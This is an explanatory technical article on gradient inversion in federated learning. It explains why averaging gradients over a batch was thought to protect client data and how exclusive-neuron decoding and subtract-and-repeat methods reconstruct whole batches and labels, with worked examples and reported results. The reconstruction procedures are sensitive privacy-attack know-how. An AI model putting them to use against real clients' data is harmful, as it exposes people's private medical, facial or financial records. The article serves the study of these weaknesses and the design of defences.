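# Does averaging gradients over a batch protect training data from reconstruction?

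## What an averaged gradient is, and why averaging was thought to be safe

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or institutions holding it. A central server sends the current model to a number of clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client uses its own data to compute a change to the model and sends back only that change. The server combines the changes, updates the model and starts another round. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithms. By 2019 Google was using the method in production. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner et al., 2019) reported roughly 10 million active devices a day, and one of the models in training was the next-word predictor for the Gboard phone keyboard.

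The change that a client sends back is computed from a gradient. A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function measures how far the network's output for a training sample is from the correct answer, called the label. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter were increased slightly, and training moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In FedSGD, the simplest protocol, a client returns one gradient. In FedAvg, it takes several training steps locally and returns the net change in the parameters.

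A client rarely computes its gradient from one sample. It takes a batch of B samples and averages, for reasons that have nothing to do with privacy: averages suit parallel hardware and make training converge faster, as Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Security Boundary of Data Reconstruction via Neuron Exclusivity Analysis*, note. Write θ for the parameters, ℓ for the loss and $(x_i, y_i)$ for the i-th sample and its label. The averaged gradient is then

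$$G = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta).$$

G has one entry per weight, and each entry is the mean of B numbers, one from each sample. G therefore has the same number of entries for a batch of 1,000 as for a single sample.

Gradient inversion is the attempt to reconstruct the samples from G. The usual attacker is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the training protocol and only analyses what it receives. It knows the network's architecture and parameters because it sent them out. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) allows this server to store and study each client's update separately, but not to redesign the network or send out parameters chosen to make the data easier to extract. A server that does either is a stronger attacker, called an active server.

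### What one sample gives away

Without averaging there is almost nothing to invert. Suppose the network begins with a fully connected layer of m neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of all d input values and adds a constant, its bias:

$$z = Wx + b,$$

where W has m rows and d columns. Each entry of z then passes through a ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron whose value survives is active for that sample.

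Call the derivative of the sample's loss with respect to $z_j$ the error signal of neuron j, and write it $\delta_j$. It tells how much the loss would change if the input to that neuron's ReLU changed, and it is zero where the ReLU is inactive. Since $z_j$ is the sum of the products $W_{jk}x_k$ plus $b_j$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{jk}} = \delta_j\, x_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = \delta_j .$$

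The weight gradient of neuron j is therefore the input vector x multiplied by one number, the neuron's error signal, and the bias gradient is that number. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns x. For example, if x = (2, 1) and the error signal is 0.5, the server receives a weight gradient of (1, 0.5) and a bias gradient of 0.5, and can divide them to recover (2, 1).

Everything else, including the later layers, the loss function and the label, affects these gradients only through $\delta_j$, which cancels. Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, drew attention to this kind of leakage and proposed encrypting the updates in response. Geiping and colleagues later extended the result to networks of any depth and any loss function. They proved that one fully connected layer with a bias is enough, provided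 that only fully connected layers come before it and that each of them receives some non-zero derivative. The attacker recovers that layer's input and works backwards to the data.

Zhu and Blaschko (2020) point out in *R-GAP* that the ratio yields a separate copy of x for every neuron with a non-zero error signal, so an attacker facing noisy gradients can average the copies. They also note that a designer can prevent this division by leaving out the bias terms, though other ways of solving for x remain.

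### What averaging changes

Now let a client average over two samples, (2, 1) and (0, 3), both of which activate neuron 1. Their error signals there are 0.5 and −0.25. The server receives

$$\tfrac12\big[\,0.5\,(2,1) - 0.25\,(0,3)\,\big] = (0.5,\,-0.125)$$

as the neuron's weight gradient, and ½(0.5 − 0.25) = 0.125 as its bias gradient. The ratio is (4, −1), which is neither sample.

The point (4, −1) still lies on the straight line through the two samples. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) gives the general form. For any batch, the ratio at a neuron is a weighted sum of the inputs, where each sample's weight is its error signal divided by the sum of all the error signals at that neuron. The weights always add up to one, which makes the sum an affine combination. Here the weights are 2 and −1, and 2·(2, 1) − (0, 3) = (4, −1). The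 ratio lies outside the segment between the samples because the error signals have opposite signs. With signals of 0.5 and 0.25, it would have fallen between the samples, at about (1.33, 1.67), and would have looked like a plausible sample. If the two signals had cancelled exactly, the bias gradient would have been zero and the ratio undefined.

So averaging defeats the simple division at any neuron to which several samples contribute. But that may not be enough to protect the samples, because the server has the gradients of all m neurons and of the later layers.

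### What counts as recovery

Exact recovery means obtaining a sample up to numerical error, as the single-sample ratio does, while approximate recovery means producing something that resembles the sample. For a batch, exact recovery means recovering the set of samples but not their order, because order doesn't affect the average.

For images the common measure of resemblance is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1,

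$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean of the squared differences between the original's pixel values and the reconstruction's. Higher is closer. At 20 dB the typical pixel is off by a tenth of the full brightness range, at 40 dB by a hundredth, and the figure has no upper limit as the error goes to zero.

PSNR is a rough guide to privacy. It compares images pixel by pixel, so a recognisable face shifted slightly to the left can score badly. Geiping and colleagues found in one comparison that reconstructions from a trained network looked better than those from an untrained one, even though their mean PSNR was about 6 dB lower. Averaging PSNR over a batch can also hide one recognisable image among many unreadable ones.

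### The case for safety

For several years, researchers and engineers largely assumed, for plausible reasons, that averaging gradients over a batch was enough to protect the training data. Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021) write in *See through Gradients* that the field had "presumed" averaging "to be safe" and thought larger batches were safer still. According to *SPEAR* (2024), a paper on exact recovery, researchers assumed that exact reconstruction was infeasible for any batch larger than one.

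The best reason to think averaging was safe is that many different batches might produce the same average. At neuron 1 in the example, the server has three numbers from which to recover the four coordinates of the two samples, and it doesn't know the two error signals either. The samples (1, 0) and (0, ⅓), with error signals 1 and −0.75, would have given exactly the same weight and bias gradients. If this ambiguity persisted across the whole network, no amount of computing power would let the server identify the real batch from G, because other batches would produce the same G. Pan and colleagues set the averaged gradient of an unknown batch equal to the observed one and ask whether this equation has a unique solution. Uniqueness can fail even for B = 1. For a two-class classifier without bias terms, Zhu and Blaschko describe "twin data", an input that differs from the real one but yields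 an identical gradient.

Averaging also erases the order of the examples, so all 8! = 40,320 orderings of a batch of eight have the same gradient. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) describes an attack that adjusts dummy data until its gradient matches the observed one, and attributes the attack's slow convergence on batches to these permutations. Losing the order makes the attacker's search harder, but it is a much weaker reason to think the data is private, since a patient whose scan is recovered third instead of first is no better off.

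Experiments also suggested that averaging made reconstruction harder. Pan and colleagues note that the attack of Zhu and colleagues needed ten times as many iterations at a batch size of eight as at one. Geiping and colleagues used a stronger method, but their reconstructions still got much worse with larger batches. On small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, with five local passes over the data, their mean PSNR fell from about 25 dB for a single image to under 17 dB for a batch of eight, roughly a sevenfold increase in squared error. In a batch of 100, most images were unrecognisable, but a few could still be made out. This surprised them, because they had thought averaging might distort every image about equally.

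The designers of federated learning were more cautious than the people who later presumed that averaging was safe. McMahan and colleagues used the data processing inequality from information theory to argue that an update can never contain more information about the data than the data themselves, and added that it will generally contain much less. The theorem sets only an upper limit, so it allows for a gradient from which every sample can be recovered. Their second claim is an expectation. In a footnote, they called the sum of many gradients from a dense network "a harder target" for attackers but acknowledged that attacks were still possible. Bonawitz and colleagues wrote that the "ephemeral and focused nature" of the updates enhances privacy, but declined to state specific guarantees for their platform. They named further protections that an application could add, including differential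 privacy, which uses noise to limit how much any one sample can affect what is released.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, still recommend larger batches as a defence against attacks that work by matching gradients. They support the advice with a theorem in which a bound on the reconstruction error grows with the square root of the batch size, B. The theorem gives the advice only limited support. It assumes that the attacker's objective is strongly convex, like a bowl with one lowest point, whereas Bouros and Liavas describe the objectives they optimise as highly non-convex. The bound is also an upper bound, so it limits how large the error can be but does not show that the error must be large. Finally, the theorem measures error over the whole batch, which would grow with the square root of B even if every pixel were off by the same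 fixed amount at every batch size. The paper's experiments support the recommendation better, because matching attacks became less effective as batches grew.

### Counting equations and unknowns

The obvious objection to the presumption is that the server can have more equations than unknowns. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3,072. A first layer of m = 1,000 neurons has 1,000 × 3,072 weights, so the server receives about 3.07 million weight gradients from that layer alone. A batch of 128 images contains 128 × 3,072, or about 393,000, unknown pixel values, which gives the server nearly eight equations for every unknown. The number of gradients stays fixed while the number of unknowns grows in proportion to the batch size B, so the two are equal only when B = m = 1,000.

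The imbalance also occurs with data other than images. Bonawitz and colleagues observed that for some models, such as recurrent networks for language, the update can be larger than the raw data behind it. These numbers are a reason to doubt that averaging is a kind of compression that must lose details for lack of room.

But comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns doesn't show whether the inputs can be recovered. For linear equations, the number of independent equations decides whether the solution is unique. The gradient equations are nonlinear because the unknown inputs are multiplied by unknown error signals, which themselves depend on the inputs through every later layer. The pair x² = 1 and x⁴ = 1 has more equations than unknowns but still has two solutions, while the single equation x² + y² = 0 determines two real unknowns. Geiping and colleagues also raise the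 problem of conditioning. Even with more parameters than pixels, quite different images may have nearly equal gradients, and then even a unique solution can be very hard to find in practice.

The equations may also be redundant. In the two-sample example, every neuron that has a ratio gives a point on the line through (2, 1) and (0, 3), where the coordinates add up to 3. A second neuron with a different ratio would let the server determine this line and rule out the impostor batch (1, 0) and (0, ⅓), which lies on another line. Further neurons would only add points on the same line. The server still couldn't tell where on the line the two samples are, because (1, 2) and (3, 0) would fit as well as the actual samples if the error signals could take any values.

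The same thing happens at full scale. The layer's weight gradient is the product of an m by B table of error signals and a B by d table of inputs, so its rank is at most B, as *SPEAR* sets out. The rank is the number of independent rows; every other row is a combination of those. In a 1,000 by 3,072 matrix of rank 128, only 128 × (1,000 + 3,072 − 128), or about 505,000, of the 3.07 million numbers can vary freely. The attacker also doesn't know the 128,000 error signals, which brings the unknowns to about 521,000. Instead of a surplus, there is now a shortfall of about 16,000, which the layer's bias gradients reduce by only 128.

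That revised count doesn't prove that averaging is safe either, because it treats the error signals as free variables, when the samples, their labels and the known parameters determine every one of them. The ReLU also sets many of them to exactly zero, about half in a freshly initialised network, and each zero removes a sample from the mixture at that neuron. If (2, 1) activated a neuron and (0, 3) did not, that neuron would give a ratio of exactly (2, 1).

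## Recovery when a neuron responds to only one sample

Suppose that neuron 2 is active for (2, 1), with an error signal of 0.4, and inactive for (0, 3), whose error signal there is therefore zero. The averaged weight gradient of neuron 2 is

$$\tfrac12\big[\,0.4\,(2,1) + 0\,(0,3)\,\big] = (0.4,\,0.2),$$

and its averaged bias gradient is ½(0.4 + 0) = 0.2. The ratio is (2, 1), which is the first sample. Averaging halved both gradients, and the halving cancels in the division. In a batch of B samples both gradients shrink by a factor of B instead, and the ratio stays the same.

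In *All You Need Is Matplotlib*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2022) plotted rescaled gradients from a batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images. Some of the resulting pictures were single, identifiable images, although the researchers had expected each one to resemble an average of the whole batch.

An exclusive neuron is one that exactly one sample in the batch activates, as with neuron 2. If the first layer is fully connected and has biases, the server can reconstruct a sample exactly from the gradients of one exclusive neuron in that layer. The server still has to find such neurons, since it receives gradients and not activations. If the data are pixel values, which can't be negative, it can easily discard a ratio like (4, −1), but a mixture such as (1.33, 1.67) would look like a valid sample.

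Repetition is a better sign that a ratio is a real sample rather than a mixture. If neuron 3 is also exclusive to (2, 1), its ratio is again (2, 1), whatever its error signal. Two neurons that both samples activate usually give different mixtures, because the error signals depend on each neuron's own outgoing weights. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) state in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* that a sample with one exclusive neuron typically has several, so real samples appear as duplicates among the ratios.

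### Decoding a whole batch

Pan and colleagues built an attack that uses exclusive neurons to reconstruct entire batches, including labels, in fully connected ReLU networks. It doesn't need the batch size or divide by the first layer's bias gradients. It requires sufficient exclusivity, their term for every sample having at least two exclusive neurons in the last ReLU layer and at least one in each earlier ReLU layer. Since no two samples can share an exclusive neuron, a batch of B samples requires at least 2B neurons in the last ReLU layer and at least B in each earlier one.

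The attack starts at the output end. A classifier with K classes turns its K outputs into probabilities, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The derivative of this loss with respect to the outputs is a list of K numbers, the loss vector. For sample i with label $y_i$ and predicted probabilities $p_{ic}$, it is

$$g_{ic} = p_{ic} - 1 \ \text{ if } c = y_i, \qquad g_{ic} = p_{ic} \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

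Only the entry for the correct class is negative, and the entries add up to zero.

Let the network have H ReLU layers, and let $W_0, \dots, W_H$ be its weight matrices and $G_0, \dots, G_H$ the corresponding parts of the averaged gradient. If $a_{ij}$ is the output of neuron j in the last ReLU layer for sample i, then the gradient of the weight from that neuron to class c is

$$[G_H]_{cj} = \frac1B \sum_{i=1}^{B} g_{ic}\, a_{ij}.$$

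When neuron j is exclusive to sample i, the sum has only one nonzero term. Dividing the entry for class c by the entry for class 1 cancels both $a_{ij}$ and B, leaving $g_{ic}/g_{i1}$. This ratio is the same for every neuron exclusive to sample i.

For the two samples of the running example, take three classes and suppose that (2, 1) has the loss vector (0.2, −0.5, 0.3) and (0, 3) has (0.4, 0.4, −0.8). Neuron 1 responds equally to both samples, neurons 2 and 3 are exclusive to (2, 1), and neurons 4 and 5 are exclusive to (0, 3). The server computes these ratios:

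| Neuron | Class 2 ÷ class 1 | Class 3 ÷ class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.17 | −0.83 |
| 2 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | −2 |
| 5 | 1 | −2 |

Two values repeat, so the server can tell that the batch has two samples and which neurons are exclusive to each. A value that occurs only once could be a sample or a mixture of samples, so the condition requires two exclusive neurons per sample in the last layer.

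Each sample's label is the class whose entry in the loss vector has a different sign from the rest. The loss vector of (2, 1) is proportional to (1, −2.5, 1.5), so its label is class 2. The label of (0, 3) is class 3. With K = 2 the method can't start, because the two entries of every loss vector are equal and opposite, which makes the ratio −1 at every neuron, shared or exclusive. Pan and colleagues ran the attack on datasets with at least five classes.

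The ratios don't determine the overall size of each loss vector. The vector's negative entry is minus the total probability that the network gave to the wrong classes, so it lies between −1 and 0. Pan and colleagues suggest picking a value in the allowed range or running a binary search. Their pseudocode sets the size to two thirds of the maximum, which amounts to assuming that the network gave the correct class a probability of one third.

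### Reading the activation patterns backwards

The attacker next needs to know which neurons each sample activated. If only sample i activates a particular neuron in the last ReLU layer, then by the chain rule the gradient of that neuron's incoming weights is its error signal for sample i times the layer below's outputs for sample i. Inactive neurons output zero, so the non-zero entries in this gradient show which neurons sample i activated in the layer below.

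Doing this for every sample gives all the activation patterns in that layer. A neuron that is active in only one pattern is exclusive, and the attacker uses it to read the layer below in the same way, repeating the process down to the first ReLU layer. One exclusive neuron per sample is enough in these layers, because the attacker already knows which sample activates it.

For each remaining shared neuron in the last ReLU layer, the attacker can calculate what every sample would contribute to the bias gradient if it activated the neuron, then look for the set of samples whose contributions add up to the observed gradient times the batch size. If (2, 1) would contribute 0.5 to neuron 1 and (0, 3) would contribute −0.25, the possible totals are 0, 0.5, −0.25 and 0.25. The observed bias gradient of 0.125, multiplied by the batch size of two, is 0.25, so both samples activated the neuron. A batch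 of eight has 256 possible sets, and the number doubles with each further sample. Pan and colleagues search them with dynamic programming, which reuses partial sums.

### What is left is linear

With the loss vectors and activation patterns in hand, the attacker can calculate every error signal. The first layer's gradient then becomes a set of ordinary linear equations in the samples. Writing $\delta_i$ for the column of sample i's error signals in that layer, they are

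$$G_0 = \frac1B \sum_{i=1}^{B} \delta_i\, x_i^{\top},$$

where only the $x_i$ are unknown. In the example, neuron 1 gives $0.5\,x_1 - 0.25\,x_2 = (1, -0.25)$ and neuron 2 gives $0.4\,x_1 = (0.8, 0.4)$. The only solution is (2, 1) and (0, 3). The impostor batches that fitted neuron 1 before did so by using other error signals, and those are no longer free to vary.

For batches that meet the condition, the same step also removes the apparent shortage of equations. The 1,000-neuron layer with 128 images seemed to have too few equations because its error signals were unknown, and now they are known. Many of the equations are still redundant, but the solution is unique because each sample has at least one exclusive neuron, whose equations contain only that sample.

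Pan and colleagues solve the equations from all layers by least squares, and their Theorem 1 bounds the error. Let $\beta_h$ be the share of entries in $G_h$ that are not zero. Under sufficient exclusivity the attacker recovers every label exactly, and the reconstructed inputs $\hat{x}_i$ satisfy

$$\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i\rVert^2 < O\!\left(\sum_{h=0}^{H}\varepsilon_h\,(1-\beta_h)\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\right).$$

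The guarantee is looser when $\varepsilon_h$ is larger. This number has to grow when the gradient of layer h has more zeros, the batch is larger or the input has more dimensions, and it can be smaller when the layer is wider.

The theorem's big-O bound leaves the constant unspecified, so it can't be converted into a PSNR. The theorem also assumes that the attacker has the correct size for each loss vector. Under that assumption, the bound is looser than necessary, because the weight gradient at an exclusive neuron of the first layer is $\delta x/B$ with δ and B known, and dividing by δ/B gives x exactly.

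If the first layer has biases, δ does not need to be known separately, because the bias gradient equals δ/B and the weight gradient can be divided by it. One exclusive neuron per sample in the first layer is then enough to recover all the inputs. The rest of the procedure recovers the labels and the batch size, and provides a way to proceed when the first layer has no biases.

### Results on batches of eight

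Pan and colleagues tested the attack on networks with one ReLU layer of 512 neurons, using batches of eight that met the condition. The datasets were CIFAR-10, Facescrub (celebrity portraits) and three sets of small medical images. For comparison, they ran the gradient-matching attacks of Zhu and colleagues and of Geiping and colleagues. Each cell gives the mean PSNR in decibels over ten trials, followed by the share of the batch's labels that the attack found.

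| Dataset | Zhu and colleagues | Geiping and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.75; 47.5% | 12.50; 77.5% | 48.12; 100% |
| RetinaMNIST | 4.48; 50% | 4.97; 51.3% | 19.88; 100% |
| DermaMNIST | 10.87; 45% | 17.11; 77.5% | 41.42; 100% |
| OrganMNIST | 7.77; 37.5% | 12.95; 77.5% | 43.56; 100% |
| Facescrub | 6.94; 47.5% | 11.59; 58.8% | 35.48; 100% |

The difference between 12 dB and 48 dB is large enough to change the conclusion about whether averaging protects these batches. The typical pixel is off by about a quarter of the brightness range at 12 dB, compared with less than half a percent at 48 dB. When 71 graduate students ranked reconstructions and originals by how recognisable they were, the new reconstructions for fully connected networks scored slightly higher than the originals.

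The mean PSNRs slightly overstate the attack's accuracy. On OrganMNIST the mean PSNR was nearly 44 dB, but the mean squared error was 0.012, which corresponds to about 19 dB. The two can differ so much only if some reconstructions were nearly perfect and others were poor. Errors in the size of the loss vector may explain some of the poor ones. In a network without biases, a loss vector that is a third too large makes the reconstructed sample a quarter too small, and the linear equations fit just as well. Results above 40 dB require the size to be correct to within a few percent, and a fixed guess of two thirds would rarely be that close on its own. A server with access to the first-layer bias gradients does not have to guess the size.

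The success comes more from the decoding than from a general weakness of these batches. Pan and colleagues also ran the attack of Geiping and colleagues, which doesn't look for exclusive neurons, on Facescrub. Exclusive neurons hardly helped it, as its mean PSNR was 11.83 dB on batches adjusted to meet the condition and 11.55 dB on the same batches unadjusted.

Once a batch qualified, changes to the network had little effect on reconstruction quality. The PSNR showed no clear trend as the layer grew from 300 to 700 neurons on DermaMNIST, or as the number of ReLU layers rose from one to four on OrganMNIST, and it stayed above 20 dB in most of these cases. On CIFAR-10 it stayed above 40 dB throughout 100 epochs (passes over the data) of training. The attack relies on algebra that holds for any weights, whereas some matching attacks work best on untrained networks.

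### How many batches qualify

The danger of the attack therefore depends largely on how often batches have sufficient exclusivity. Pan and colleagues drew 1,000 random batches of eight for each of a range of networks and counted those that met this condition. Network width had a strong effect on the count. With a single ReLU layer of 1,000 neurons, more than 60% of the RetinaMNIST batches qualified.

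Depth had a less regular effect. With 512 neurons per layer, the share was usually highest for two or three ReLU layers and dropped steeply beyond that, presumably because each added layer is another place where a sample can lack an exclusive neuron. During training, the share fell on Facescrub but rose and then levelled off on DermaMNIST.

Pan and colleagues infer from the 60% figure that an attacker could reconstruct that share of batches with high recognisability. RetinaMNIST is weak support for this, because it is the only dataset where their reconstructions averaged under 20 dB. In another respect, the figure is too low as a measure of the danger. A batch fails the test if just one of its eight samples has fewer than two exclusive neurons, but a server with first-layer bias gradients could still extract every sample in that batch that has at least one.

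These counts are all for batches of eight. Pan and colleagues also present results for batches of up to 128 Facescrub images, as evidence that the attack scales to realistic sizes. Mean PSNR fell only from 37.8 dB for a single image to 35.1 dB for 128, while for the attack of Geiping and colleagues it fell from 14.1 to 11.2 dB. But Pan and colleagues had first perturbed each image slightly, using an algorithm that steers an input towards a chosen activation pattern, until the batch met the condition.

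The experiment shows that increasing the batch size does little to weaken the attack when exclusivity is guaranteed. It doesn't show whether ordinary batches of 128 images have exclusivity, and an honest-but-curious server can't perturb a client's images to ensure that they do. The requirement is severe at that size, because at least 256 of the 512 neurons in the paper's standard network would each have to respond to exactly one of the 128 images.

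### The chance of an exclusive neuron

A simple model suggests that this almost never happens. Suppose each sample activates each neuron with probability one half, independently of the others. The chance that a given sample is the only one to activate a neuron is $(1/2)^B$, and there are B candidates, so

$$P(\text{exclusive}) = \frac{B}{2^B}.$$

For B = 8 this is 1 in 32. A layer of 1,000 neurons would have about 31 exclusive neurons, or four per sample, and about 44% of batches would have at least two for every sample. With 512 neurons, fewer than 2% of batches would. The model reproduces the strong effect of width, and its 44% at 1,000 neurons isn't far from the share observed on RetinaMNIST.

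The model predicts that exclusive neurons are very rare in larger batches. At B = 16, a layer of 1,000 neurons would have 0.24 exclusive neurons on average, and at B = 100 the chance that a given neuron is exclusive is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. If real networks behaved this way, averaging over a hundred samples would effectively prevent this kind of recovery.

A neuron can respond to only one sample in a batch even when nobody has tampered with the weights. Boenisch and colleagues perfectly extracted roughly 21 of 100 ImageNet images from a network with untampered weights and 1,000 neurons in its first layer. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi used a network with 1,024 neurons and ordinary random weights, and found that 17 samples in a batch of 256 each had a neuron that responded to no other sample.

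The error in the model is the assumption that every neuron is equally easy to activate. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi split each sample into the batch mean $\bar{x}$ and its deviation from that mean. The input to neuron j's ReLU for sample i is then

$$z_{ij} = \big(w_j^{\top}\bar{x} + b_j\big) + w_j^{\top}(x_i - \bar{x}),$$

where $w_j$ holds the neuron's weights. The first bracket is the same for every sample. For photographs, whose pixel values are all positive, it can be large compared with the second term. A neuron with a large positive baseline is active for nearly the whole batch, and one with a large negative baseline for hardly any of it. Some neurons in between are just far enough below zero that only an unusual sample can activate them.

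If a neuron is active for each sample with probability q, the chance that it is exclusive is $Bq(1-q)^{B-1}$. This peaks at q = 1/B, where it is about 37% even for large batches. If the values of q were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the layer, the average chance would be exactly 1/(B + 1), which gives about ten exclusive neurons in a layer of 1,000 when B = 100. The real number must be at least 21 to account for the images that Boenisch and colleagues extracted, so the even spread still underestimates the number of exclusive neurons, but by a small factor rather than 26 orders of magnitude.

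Because of this, a sample's chance of having a neuron that responds only to it falls gradually as the batch grows. Wider layers offset this effect. Boenisch and colleagues also found that the share of samples they could extract rose with the number of neurons and fell with batch size.

Similarity between samples can also work in the client's favour. A lemma in *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) implies that a neuron with random Gaussian weights and no bias is active for both of two inputs with probability (π − θ)/2π, where θ is the angle between them. It is therefore active for exactly one of them with probability θ/π. This is one half for inputs at right angles, as in the simple model, but one sixth for two similar images at 30 degrees. Similarity thus makes neurons that respond to only one sample rarer in a batch of two, but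 in a batch of a hundred, the same correlation leaves some neurons inactive for almost all samples.

Some samples therefore leak more than others. In the network of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, the ImageNet images that activated the rarest neurons were visibly atypical and darker than the rest. A client whose data include one unusual patient or transaction may be exposing that record while the ordinary ones stay mixed together. Some samples can't have an exclusive neuron in the first layer under any weights. As Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cutting Through Privacy*, such a neuron has to separate its sample from all the others with a flat boundary, which is impossible for a sample that lies among them.

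## Subtracting recovered samples to reach the rest of the batch

The boundary of neuron j is the hyperplane where $w_j^{\top}x + b_j = 0$, which is a line when d = 2 and a plane when d = 3. The neuron is active on only one side of the boundary.

A third sample at (1, 2) would be halfway between the two in the running example, (2, 1) and (0, 3). A neuron's input for (1, 2) is the average of its inputs for the other two samples, whatever its weights. If that average is positive, at least one of the two inputs must be positive, so no neuron can respond to (1, 2) alone. The same argument covers any sample that is a weighted average of others with no negative weights. All such averages make up the convex hull of the batch, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Only samples at the corners of the hull can have an exclusive neuron.

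Diana and colleagues turn this into a limit on every attack that relies on isolating samples. From one gradient, such an attack can recover at most as many samples as the hull has corners, however many neurons the layer has and whatever weights the server chooses. They combine this with known results on random points, which say how fast the expected number of corners can grow with the batch size when d is fixed:

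| Distribution of the samples | Growth in corners, at most | For d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in a ball | $B^{(d-1)/(d+1)}$ | $B^{1/3}$ |
| Uniform in a cube | $(\log B)^{d-1}$ | $\log B$ |
| Standard Gaussian | $(\log B)^{(d-1)/2}$ | $\sqrt{\log B}$ |

All of these grow more slowly than B, so the share of the batch that isolation can reach eventually falls towards zero. It falls fastest when d is small. If each sample is a single number, only the largest and smallest are corners, even in a batch of a million. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives 10 corners for 1,000 samples in a ball when d = 2, about 285 when d = 10 and about 976 when d = 561. Diana and colleagues therefore expect isolation to work worst on tabular data, such as clinical or financial records with few columns.

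The bound hardly matters for images. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem that a new point from a high-dimensional ball is unlikely to fall inside the convex hull of earlier points until there are about $2^{d/2}/d$ of them, where $d$ is the dimension. That is about 50 points for $d = 20$, but a number with more than 450 digits for CIFAR-10 images. They also reduced 50,000 real CIFAR-10 images to 30 numbers each by random projection, and even then only 15% of new images fell inside the hull.

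The experiments of Balestriero and colleagues show that the dimension that matters is that of the smallest flat space containing the data. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional, yet every point on it is a corner of the hull. This weakens the suggestion by Diana and colleagues that fewer images might be recoverable than their theorem predicts, because image data often lie near a curved surface of much lower dimension. The bound also doesn't apply to some tables. If every column holds a yes or a no, each distinct record is a corner of a cube, so the hull protects none of them.

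In practice, a shortage of suitable neurons can limit isolation well before the hull does. Diana and colleagues tested an isolation attack on HARUS, a table of smartphone sensor readings with 561 columns, using 1,000 neurons whose weights the server had altered to make isolation more likely. One round recovered 51% of a batch of 32, 24% of a batch of 64 and 10% of a batch of 128. When the server repeated the attack on the batch of 64 over ten rounds, it recovered 83%. Most of the additional samples were already corners in the first round, but no neuron had isolated them.

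### Subtract and repeat

The bound applies only to attacks that stop once they have collected the isolated samples. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also subtract each recovered sample's contribution from the gradient, which can isolate other samples. In the running example, the server already has (2, 1) from neuron 2, while neuron 1's gradient still mixes (2, 1) with (0, 3). To remove (2, 1) from that mixture, the server needs the sample's error signal at neuron 1, which depends on the sample's label.

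The server can work out the label from its own copy of the model. Let $J_{cj}$ be the rate at which the network's output for class c rises with the input to neuron j's ReLU. By the chain rule, the error signal of sample i at an active neuron j is

$$\delta_{ij} = \sum_{c=1}^{K} p_{ic}\,J_{cj} - J_{y_i j}.$$

Once the server has the sample, it can compute everything on the right side except the label $y_i$. It can also observe the left side at an exclusive neuron, because the bias gradient there is $\delta_{ij}/B$. It then tries all K labels and keeps the one that makes the two sides match.

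For (2, 1), the network's probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. In a two-layer network, $J_{cj}$ is the weight from neuron j to class c. Suppose neuron 2's weights to the three classes are 1, −0.4 and 0. The sum in the formula is 0.2 − 0.2 + 0 = 0, so the error signal would be −1 for class 1, 0.4 for class 2 and 0 for class 3. Averaging over two samples halves these, giving bias gradients of −0.5, 0.2 and 0. The server observed 0.2, so the label is class 2.

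With the label, the server can compute the sample's full gradient, including its error signal of 0.5 at neuron 1. The sample contributed ½ · 0.5 · (2, 1) = (0.5, 0.25) to the weight gradient of neuron 1 and 0.25 to its bias gradient. Subtracting these leaves

$$(0.5,\,-0.125) - (0.5,\,0.25) = (0,\,-0.375), \qquad 0.125 - 0.25 = -0.125,$$

and the ratio of the two is (0, 3), the second sample.

In a larger batch, the server subtracts all the samples it has isolated, computes the ratios again and repeats until no new samples appear. If k samples activate a neuron, the server can recover the last one after subtracting the other k − 1. Each neuron yields at most one sample this way, so recovering a whole batch requires at least as many neurons as samples.

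Subtraction also removes the geometric obstacle. Once (2, 1) is subtracted, (1, 2), which lay between two samples, becomes an endpoint of the remaining segment. Any batch of distinct samples has corners, and removing them leaves a smaller batch with corners of its own, so repeated subtraction can eventually make any sample a corner. Recovering that sample still requires a neuron in the network that separates it from the others that remain. Diana and colleagues get past their own bound differently, by having the server send altered weights over several rounds.

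The method has looser requirements for the network than the attack of Pan and colleagues. It needs only one exclusive neuron to identify a label, works with two classes, and allows the layers after the first to have any form. However, the server must know the batch size, and the first layer must have biases, although these can be zero.

### Telling a sample from a mixture

Subtracting a false sample would corrupt the remaining gradient and every later step, so the server must first recognise mixtures, which it can do with the label calculation. It feeds a candidate into its copy of the model and predicts, for each label, the bias gradient at the neurons that produced the candidate. If the candidate is a real sample, the prediction for the correct label matches the observed values exactly. A mixture was never in the batch, and the observed values are sums of several real samples' error signals,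 so its predictions could match them only by coincidence.

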